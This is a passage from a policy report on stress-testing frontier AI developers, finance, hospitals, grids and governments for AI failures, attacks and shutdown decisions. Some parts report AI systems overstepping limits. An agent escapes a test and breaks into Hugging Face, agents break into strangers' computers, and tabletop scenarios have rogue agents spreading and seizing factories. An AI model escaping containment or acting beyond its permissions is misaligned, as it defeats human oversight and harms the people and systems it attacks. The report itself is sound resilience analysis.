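| Risk assessment | Assess the most capable models against risk scenarios before release, and keep the assessment up to date | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Much as in California |
| Incidents | Report serious ones within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
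| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions, for example if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator | Not required, but the company must describe its use of outsiders | Not required |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much as in California |
| Stress test of the company | Not required | Not required | Not required |

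The European code comes closest to requiring a stress test of developers, because it makes them work through scenarios and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. But the evaluators examine the model and its safeguards, so a developer can comply without finding out how long its staff would take to withdraw a product.

California also requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. This requirement covers part of the scenario about internal agents. The law gives companies flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures, which Anthropic considers one of its strengths. Developers must explain how they would respond to a critical incident, but the law doesn't require them to rehearse the response.

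Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which have the heaviest duties under the law, one fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The rule may also discourage precise promises, because a developer can be fined for missing a yearly drill only if it has committed to one. This is a reason to require drills by law instead of relying on companies to volunteer. It cannot explain why OpenAI's drills disappeared, since the company changed its framework five months before the bill became law.

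### Developers' objections

The most practical objection is cost, since a serious test of all six scenarios would occupy the security engineers and senior managers a developer can least spare, possibly during a real incident. But developers already pay for much of this. OpenAI has an incident response team on call around the clock, and Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it expected 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. A few days of drills a year would cost little compared with these employees' salaries. A developer could start with theft and misuse, where the measurements are clearest, and the law could exempt small companies, as California's already does.

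A better objection is that publishing the results could help attackers. If a company reports that it takes six hours to notice a theft, thieves learn how fast they need to work. This is a reason to keep some results confidential, but reviewers can still see them. Anthropic's 2026 policy already provides for outside reviewers to read its risk reports with few or no redactions in some circumstances, and for the company to disclose where it has redacted the public version.

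Most of the six scenarios test the organisation more than the model, so they are little affected by another possible objection from developers, that models change faster than anyone can test them. The timings in the misuse example depend on the current filters, but a team could spend a day or two repeating that drill after each major release. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, which would be a natural schedule for repeating the drill.

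Competition is probably the objection that worries developers most. Anthropic argues that if a careful company fails a test and pauses while its rivals carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against a pause that binds only one company, and the forecast of two to three days suggests that such a pause may achieve little. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because most of the repairs in these examples, such as a speed limit on outgoing data, a brake on new accounts or a night-shift manager with the authority to block a customer, would not delay the next model.

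## Testing organisations and sectors that depend on AI

A frontier developer's customers can find out which of their own services would suffer if a model failed, how quickly, and what else would fail at the same time, even though they cannot inspect the developer's models or speed up its decisions.

### Four kinds of failure

An AI-dependent organisation can get into trouble in four ways, and a test designed for one of them may miss the others.

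| Failure | At the hospital with the scan-sorting agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI service stops | The agent goes offline for three days | Time until urgent scans wait too long |
| The service keeps running but is wrong | An update makes the agent mark urgent scans as routine | Time until someone notices, and the number of errors by then |
| Many users' systems err or act alike | Every hospital with the same agent loses it and calls the same agency for radiologists | Whether there is enough spare capacity for all of them at once |
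| Attackers use AI against the organisation | A criminal's AI agent finds an unrepaired flaw in the hospital's records system | Time to detect the attack, contain it and restore the records |

One event can combine several of these. If an attacker corrupts a widely used model, many organisations get wrong answers at once, then all lose service when the developer withdraws the model.

### Setting a limit for outages

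Britain's financial regulators judge outages by impact tolerances, the longest or largest disruption to an important service that an organisation or its regulator will accept. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, a bank has to list the services whose loss would seriously harm its customers or the financial system and set a tolerance for each. It then traces the staff, software and suppliers behind each service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. As in the nuclear tests, the bank has to assume that the disruption has happened. Banks had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances.

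An organisation can have much less time to act than its tolerance for delay suggests. In an invented example, a payments company uses AI to pick out suspicious payments, and its tolerance is that no flagged payment waits more than eight hours to be checked. When the AI is down, simple rules take over and flag 3,000 payments an hour, but the remaining staff can check only 600. The queue grows by 2,400 payments an hour, which is four hours' work. A payment flagged two hours into the outage therefore waits eight hours, and later ones wait longer, so the company has two hours to find help. With twice as many checkers, it would have five hours and 20 minutes.

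### Errors that nobody notices

Staff usually notice an outage within minutes, and they can rehearse one by switching the AI off. It is harder to test how an organisation handles wrong answers, because nobody knows when the disruption began. A limit in hours on how long a disruption may last is of little use if the organisation starts counting only when someone complains.

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. In the worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that its evaluations had not detected the problem, and that users' reports were confusing because the bugs caused different symptoms on different computing platforms. Customers who wanted to know whether their work was affected had to check it themselves.

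Checking takes a lot of labour. Suppose the hospital's agent misplaces one urgent scan in ten, putting five a day among 450 routine ones. A radiologist who checks 50 of those 455 scans at random has a 44% chance of finding a misplaced one that day. On average, the check takes a little over two days to catch the fault, and by then about 11 urgent scans have been misplaced. To have a 95% chance of catching it on the first day, the hospital would have to check 205 scans. At ten scans an hour, that would take more than 20 hours of a radiologist's time every day and cancel much of the saving from the agent.

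These figures optimistically assume that the radiologist recognises an urgent scan even when the agent has mislabelled it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. A hospital should therefore hide the agent's ranking from whoever checks it.

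The hospital could turn this into a stress test by planting the errors. Its testers would put old scans known to be urgent in the routine queue under invented names, then measure how long it takes for someone to notice and for someone with authority to act. No real patient would have to wait. If the hospital has promised to notice such errors within a day, a daily check of 50 scans would fail this test more often than it passed.

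The test should also include the clean-up. A fault that lasts 30 days leaves 13,650 supposedly routine scans to recheck, which would take ten radiologists 17 eight-hour days. If a bank's AI has been writing wrong figures into customers' accounts, last night's backup contains wrong figures too. The Bank of England used a related scenario in its 2022 cyber stress test, in which the data behind retail payments had become unreliable. The target was to complete payments by the end of the day they were due, but the Bank accepted that a firm with corrupted data may sometimes do less harm by missing the target than by restarting too soon.

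### Why a second supplier may not help

Many organisations' answer to an outage is to have a second supplier. How well this works depends on how many of the two suppliers' outages are common-cause failures. Let q be the share of the year that each supplier is down, and b the share of that downtime that comes from causes affecting both. If the rest of their outages are independent, then

hours without either supplier = 8,760 × (b × q + ((1 − b) × q)²)

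where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. With each supplier down 0.5% of the time, the results are:

| Arrangement | Time per year without any supplier |
|---|---|
| One supplier | About 44 hours |
| Two, with no shared causes | 13 minutes |
| Two, with a tenth of outages shared | 4 hours 33 minutes |
| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| Two, with a twentieth of outages shared | 2 hours 23 minutes |

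When two suppliers share causes of failure, both are down together for about 21 times as long, even though each is as reliable as before. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness cuts that time by ten minutes, while halving the overlap between two suppliers cuts it by more than two hours. An organisation may therefore benefit more from learning what its suppliers have in common than from signing another contract.

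Competing AI services can fail at the same time if they rely on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. A hospital that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both. AI companies may also share a cloud provider, a power grid or open-source software, and two products with different names may run on the same model.

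Even an independent backup can fail if too many customers switch to it at once. Suppose two AI suppliers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one goes down and all its customers move to the other, demand on the remaining supplier rises to 140% of its capacity, and it has to turn away two requests in seven. It reaches full capacity when about 43% of the failed supplier's customers switch. Hospitals that each test their backup alone on a quiet Sunday will all pass, because their tests don't include the other customers who would switch during a real outage.

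The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, found this weakness in an exercise with the Ministry of Defence. About 120 leaders from finance, government and defence faced a simulation of false satellite signals, several damaged undersea cables and a cyber attack on a cable landing station. According to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026), the FCA's chief executive said many plans that firms had made on their own failed once the simulated attack began. Firms understood their own weak points better than the ones they shared with competitors. The FCA has since asked them to test whether a backup would still work if other firms switched to it at the same time.

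### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, and a fault in the checking program let the mismatch through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

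CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That speed would have been impressive in a test of the supplier, but the withdrawal did little for machines that had already crashed, many of which had to be restarted by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered much sooner. Delta had particular trouble with the system that matches crews to flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could measure.

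A bad update to an AI model could reach as many organisations as the faulty CrowdStrike update did, and as quickly. It would be easier to repair, because the developer can restore the old version on its own servers, but it could do more harm. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers, so everyone knew within minutes that something was wrong. If a model gave bad advice in 1% of cases, the fault could go unnoticed for weeks, and restoring the old version would not undo the decisions people had already made.

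CrowdStrike had sent this type of update to all its customers at once. It has since started releasing them in stages, which limits the damage if someone monitors the early recipients closely enough to notice a problem. With an AI model, noticing a problem again depends on detecting wrong answers.

YAC News reports that a more recent outage, caused by a power failure in Google Cloud's London region on 20 October 2026, disrupted Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The last three belong to the same group, so a customer who kept accounts at both Lloyds and Halifax in case one failed could have found both unavailable. The FCA says more than 40% of the cyber incidents firms reported to it in 2025 involved a supplier or other third party.

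### Attackers with AI

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how AI is changing the attacks that banks must survive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one of AISI's reverse-engineering challenges in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The Bank also noted that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there did not prove that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank.

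Attacks by AI agents on ordinary targets have already caused damage. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an account by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of incidents in which AI agents tried to exploit one internet-facing system after another. Some services went down, and the attackers got into some systems. None of the weaknesses was new, but the agents worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. An organisation that responds quickly enough in tests against human attackers may therefore be too slow against AI agents.

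Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but every flaw they find needs a repair, and repairs can cause outages, as a CrowdStrike update did. The Bank of England cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. If a bank installs 20 software repairs a month and one in a thousand causes an outage, it can expect such an outage about once every four years. If it installs 20 times as many and the failure rate stays the same, it can expect one every two and a half months.

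The Bank set out three scenarios for the coming years. In the best, defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, though constant repairs strain staff and cause some outages. In the middle one, large firms cope, but a weakness at a smaller shared supplier, or in telecoms or energy, disrupts many firms at once. In the worst, attackers get the strongest tools quickly and known flaws pile up faster than anyone can repair them. Suppliers may then be unable to help all their clients at once, and firms may have to install repairs they have not properly tested.

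These are sketches and would need more detail to serve as stress tests, but managers could use the worst one to rehearse deciding whether to leave a known security flaw open overnight or install a fix that might bring down the payment system. The Bank also concluded that AI may raise the bar for what counts as "severe but plausible", because faster and more widespread disruption has become more credible. A bank that passed in 2024 might therefore not pass again.

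### What finance has tested and what it plans

Finance has gone further than most sectors in testing for AI, partly because of pressure from politicians. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign counterparts to develop simulations of AI trading agents. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published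 two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use AI, for firms to use in their own tests.

The plans became firmer in November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

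| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB cyber test | 109 banks | An attack damages the databases of core systems | Run in 2024 |
| FCA and Ministry of Defence exercise | About 120 leaders | Damaged cables, false satellite signals and a cyber attack | Run; findings published in September 2026 |
| British industry simulation | Financial firms and authorities | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Run in October 2026 |
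| British authorities' exercise | Financial authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI at once | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Bank of England operational test | Financial firms | Disruption related to frontier AI | Planned for 2027 |

The two exercises that centre on AI had not yet taken place, but the completed ones covered many of the same problems. The October exercise simulated a cloud failure, which is close to what banks would face if a large AI supplier went down, because much AI runs in the same data centres.

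The ECB's test, which ran from January to July 2024, is a good model. Banks had to assume that all their preventive measures had failed. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted evidence, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their systems and receive a visit from supervisors, which tested more than a tabletop exercise would have. The published scenario did not include AI. The results fed into supervisors' general assessment of each bank, but did not directly change how much capital it had to hold.

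G7 financial authorities rehearsed their response to a cross-border cyber attack in 2019 and April 2024, and they plan further drills. Such exercises can show whether regulators would share information quickly enough, but they do not test whether a bank could work without an AI model it relies on. Sharing information quickly matters because a British bank may rely on an American model running in an Irish data centre.

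The Bank's plans also differ from what the MPs requested. The committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks, such as a sudden fall in prices when many trading agents sell together. The 2027 test concerns operational disruption, such as customers losing access to payments. The Bank is examining market shocks through its simulations and its scenario analysis, the latter of which includes a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, but neither method requires a particular firm to show that it would survive.

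### Would trading agents all sell at once?

The Bank of England has so far found little evidence of fully autonomous AI trading. Firms mainly use AI agents for research, coding and trade surveillance. The Bank is concerned that agents will start making trading decisions and react to bad news in the same way, so each sale pushes prices down and prompts more sales.

Economists call it herding when traders ignore their own information and follow everyone else. A standard experiment works roughly like this. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and trades at a price that reflects earlier trades. After one trader buys, the price is 70. If the second trader's hint points to 0, it cancels out the first trader's hint, so the second trader should value the asset at 50 and sell. A second trader who buys anyway because the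 first one did is herding.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, ran experiments of this kind with language models in place of people and found that the models herded less than human participants had. The main comparison was with an earlier experiment on financial professionals (Lee, 2026). In a later version of Hansen and Lee's paper, the models herded when the researchers told them to maximise profit in a setting where following others was the best strategy. Models may therefore herd less than people in some markets, but this depends on their instructions.

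The finding also doesn't cover agents that act alike because they run on the same model. Suppose 100 funds each use an AI agent that has a one in ten chance of misreading a news report as a reason to sell. If the agents make this mistake independently, about ten funds will sell, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If the agents all run on the same model and make the mistake together, there is a one in ten chance that all 100 funds sell, and otherwise none do. The average number of funds that sell is the same in both cases, but all 100 selling at once could crash the market. An experiment that looks only for herding would miss this risk, because no agent has copied another.

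An ECB experiment tests whether the type of AI affects decisions to sell shares in an investment fund. It compares language models with agents that learn by trial and error, a type already common in automated trading. Several independent agents hold shares in the same fund, and each must decide whether to sell them back. An agent may want to sell because the fund's assets look weak or because others are selling.

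The Bank of England's own simulations are part of *Project Logos* (2026), which it runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Language models will manage portfolios in an artificial market, where researchers can watch them under stress. BIS plans to compare the models with simple rule-following programs, find out what makes the models act alike, and try ways of changing their behaviour. The project was still under way in mid-2026 and is planned to produce a report on a proof of concept, so it is unlikely to show regulators how much capital a fund needs.

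Breeden has also raised the possibility of market-wide "kill switches" that would stop trading if faulty AI systems threatened financial stability, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. A simulation could test when to use one. If regulators stop trading too late, they won't prevent the crash. If they stop it too readily, funds that urgently need cash can't sell their assets, and traders may rush to sell whenever they expect a halt.

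### Suppliers that serve a whole sector

A bank can test what it would do without a supplier, but it usually can't make a company the size of Microsoft or Google take part. British regulators have had the power to make such companies take part since the Treasury began designating "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The regulators can demand information from these companies and test their resilience, but each bank remains responsible for the services it buys.

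The first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under oversight on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list by the end of the year.

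Google and Microsoft sell AI models, but the oversight covers only particular services that matter to the whole financial system. A bank that reaches an AI model through Amazon's cloud may therefore depend on a model that regulators cannot test, even though they can test the data centre. Breeden's letter says that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. Waiting until then may be reasonable, because the Bank judged in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed such a risk, but it also expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. The first designations came more than a year after the regime started, so regulators would do well to begin the process before financial firms depend fully on AI providers.

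The European Union has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that regulators designated 19 companies in November 2025 and can supervise them directly.

### Hospitals, electricity, emergency calls and government

Other essential services also rehearse disruptions but, unlike finance, they usually don't combine a set tolerance for disruption, an outside supervisor and scenarios about AI. Their experience is still useful for designing AI tests, even where the disruption did not involve AI.

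The National Health Service (NHS) in England requires hospitals to hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live one at least every three years. The need for local exercises became clear in May 2017, when the WannaCry computer virus disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but had not tested it locally. A hospital could use one of its live exercises to practise working without its AI tools for a day.

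The hospital would need to repeat that exercise, because staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need in an outage. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, the fourth radiologist the hospital keeps on call may read fewer than ten scans an hour after a few years with the agent, or read them less well.

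Electricity grids are stress-tested almost continuously. Operators run the grid so that it can lose any single large component, such as a power station or a major line, without cutting off customers, and control-room computers repeatedly simulate such losses. In North America, utilities also take part in GridEx, a large exercise on cyber and physical attacks held every two years. The same rule could apply to AI. A hospital or bank should be able to lose its largest AI supplier at any moment without interrupting its services.

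That rule protects against one failure at a time, so it may not cover many sites reacting to the same fault, as happened in Virginia in July 2024. A power line fault caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much electricity, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Each data centre had protected its own equipment sensibly, but many followed similar automatic rules. Operators kept the system stable, though some data centres had to reconnect by hand.

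Backup systems can fail when nobody has tested them under load. On 25 June 2023, a fault at BT, the company that connects Britain's 999 calls, caused nearly 14,000 attempted emergency calls to fail over ten and a half hours. Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined BT £17.5 million. It found that staff failed in their first attempt to switch to the backup system, partly because the instructions were poor. The backup then could not handle the demand. An ambulance service that uses AI to sort calls should therefore test its manual procedure during its busiest hours, with the staff who would be on duty.

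Errors that go unnoticed or uncorrected are a particular danger for governments. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme identified supposed overpayments of benefits with an automated calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The calculation was simple and involved no modern AI, and the system ran without an outage. Complaints and tribunal decisions had pointed to the error for years, so a useful test for a benefits agency would be to plant a wrong rule in a copy of its system and measure how many complaints it takes before someone with authority stops the demands.

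Britain also has a newer scheme that could serve all these sectors. The NCSC launched it in November 2026 to simulate attacks on the country's most critical organisations, and Whitehouse describes it as a way of strengthening national resilience. It could help organisations prepare for attackers who use AI, but simulated attacks will not necessarily show what happens when an organisation's own AI is wrong.

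### Are existing tests enough?

Supporters of the existing tests can cite the all-hazards approach. The rules on impact tolerances apply whatever the cause of a disruption, and a bank that can manage for a day without its cloud provider is mostly prepared for a day without its AI. British regulators have largely followed this approach. They are consulting until February 2027 on cyber risk guidance that explains how current requirements apply and adds no new rules. A separate AI test would cost money that small firms in particular may need to fix their systems, and it could draw attention to unusual scenarios when, as the NCSC found, attackers are getting in through familiar weaknesses.

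This argument is convincing for outages. Regulators can add the loss of an AI supplier to a test that already includes the loss of a cloud provider, and should make sure the backup does not use the same model. Existing tests can also cover attacks if testers give firms less time to respond and simulate an attack on many firms at once. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, made a similar request in August 2026. He asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

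The argument is much weaker when AI gives wrong answers. A bank whose service never stops would score best on a test of how quickly it can restore that service, even if its AI is turning down good customers or letting fraud through. To test for such errors, testers have to plant them, count them from when they begin, and ask how the organisation would trace and correct every decision they affected. The Bank of England's 2022 data test is a starting point, but a corrupted payment record can be spotted because it disagrees with other records, whereas a wrong judgement about a loan or a scan may look normal.

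Agents that act alike also need a different method, because no firm can discover the problem by testing only itself. In the example with 100 agents, each fund could truthfully report that its agent errs one time in ten, whether or not the agents all err at once. Only a regulator or another body with access to all the firms can test the agents together, in a simulated market or a joint exercise, and it first needs a register of which firms rely on which model.

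## Rehearsing the state's response to an AI emergency

Officials could use a register of which firms rely on which model to see whom to warn when a model fails. They would also need to know who may order the developer to withdraw the model, and on what evidence. Governments have mostly explored such questions in tabletop exercises, though the US government faced some of them in practice in June 2026.

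### How a tabletop exercise runs

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that the think tank RAND uses to rehearse responses to AI crises. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation. Each plays a member of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the first stage of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They must then recommend a response, however little they know. In the second stage the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. Afterwards they reassess their first decisions, and some groups discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Analysts compare the notes from several sessions and write a report.

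The most useful part of an exercise is that it forces participants to make decisions. An official can write in a plan that "the relevant authorities will coordinate", but in an exercise someone has to name the authority, and everyone notices if two people claim the job or nobody does. Exercises can also expose missing contacts and slow decisions.

These exercises can't show how likely the event is, because the designers decided that it would happen. They also can't show whether a technical measure would work. Some of RAND's players considered using electromagnetic pulse weapons against rogue AI agents, but they couldn't find out by discussion whether that would stop the agents.

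### An attack by an unknown culprit

Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. In it, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

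The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| Rogue AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A government that guessed wrong about who was behind an attack could mobilise against the country whose help it needed most. The players wanted faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

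They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do it. Many of the manufacturers might be abroad. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications it needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

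Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials. The results are therefore better evidence of which questions are hard than of how a real government would behave. RAND has since used the method for other crises. Another report called *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic.

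### A model the government had backed

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second stage, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download, so putting pressure on one company was no longer enough.

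The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad run of ordinary cybercrime, because nobody had agreed a threshold in advance. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They also did not know which essential services were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

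Some of these problems would be fairly easy to fix before a crisis. For example, a government that funds a developer or buys its products can make the money conditional on the developer sharing safety information.

### Exercises that led to a playbook, and two that led to less

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had held its first AI exercise in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia rehearsing a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. The definition of an incident, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered threats to an AI system, to other systems it enables or creates, and to the information stored on them. That definition fits an attack on a hospital's scan-sorting agent well, but it does not fit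 cases where an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, as several agents did in 2026.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise in which the agency tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents, but gives nobody the power to issue orders. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government's general playbooks for cyber incidents to cover AI as well.

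Two other exercises produced fewer published findings. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. The participants played American agencies and foreign governments. Later stages added signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant who concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. One of the hosts, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, later tried to supply part of such a plan by co-writing the report that proposed the warning levels from 0 to 5 described above.

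The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held a tabletop exercise in Virginia in January 2025 with emergency call handlers, other public safety officials and federal agencies. The scenarios used AI tools that were already available, and the threats ranged from delayed responses to long shutdowns of emergency systems. The group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) calls the discussions a "wake-up call" but does not identify a procedure that failed, so other emergency services can learn little from it.

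### Who declares an emergency?

The lack of a threshold was already known. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had advised the US government to define triggers for its emergency plans, staff a hotline with AI experts, clarify each agency's responsibilities and hold regular drills.

A trigger is of little use if officials can't tell whether events have met it. A bill before Congress, discussed below, would allow emergency orders when an AI system's unintended conduct has killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario are well above that threshold, but for the first week nobody knew that AI had caused them. It would be safer to declare an emergency based on consequences that officials can count, such as deaths or hospitals out of service. Powers that apply only to AI could follow once investigators have found the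 cause.

### Who may order a shutdown?

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company considered this weakness too minor to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

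Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was formally a requirement to obtain an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such private letters about computer chips, but never one this broad. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The commerce secretary's terms, quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, included telling the government about any malicious activity. Access was back by the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

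The episode is good evidence that the US government can get a model withdrawn quickly when it runs on the developer's own service, but the procedure was much weaker. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu complained that Washington had improvised with a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" (*AI is already too powerful*, Lieu, 2026). Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

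Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed such a process in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). After an incident, the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but that would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. CISA, which coordinates voluntary information sharing, would become responsible for enforcing shutdowns. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

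As introduced, the bill might not have applied to either of the events that Lieu cites in support of it. The first is the June order. The bill would let the secretary act only after certain kinds of incident, and these do not appear to include a way round a model's safeguards that has not yet led to harm. The second is a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, whereas this breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Officials could have found both gaps in an afternoon by replaying the two events against the draft law.

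In EU countries, the main decision may belong to the European Commission rather than the national cabinet, because the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

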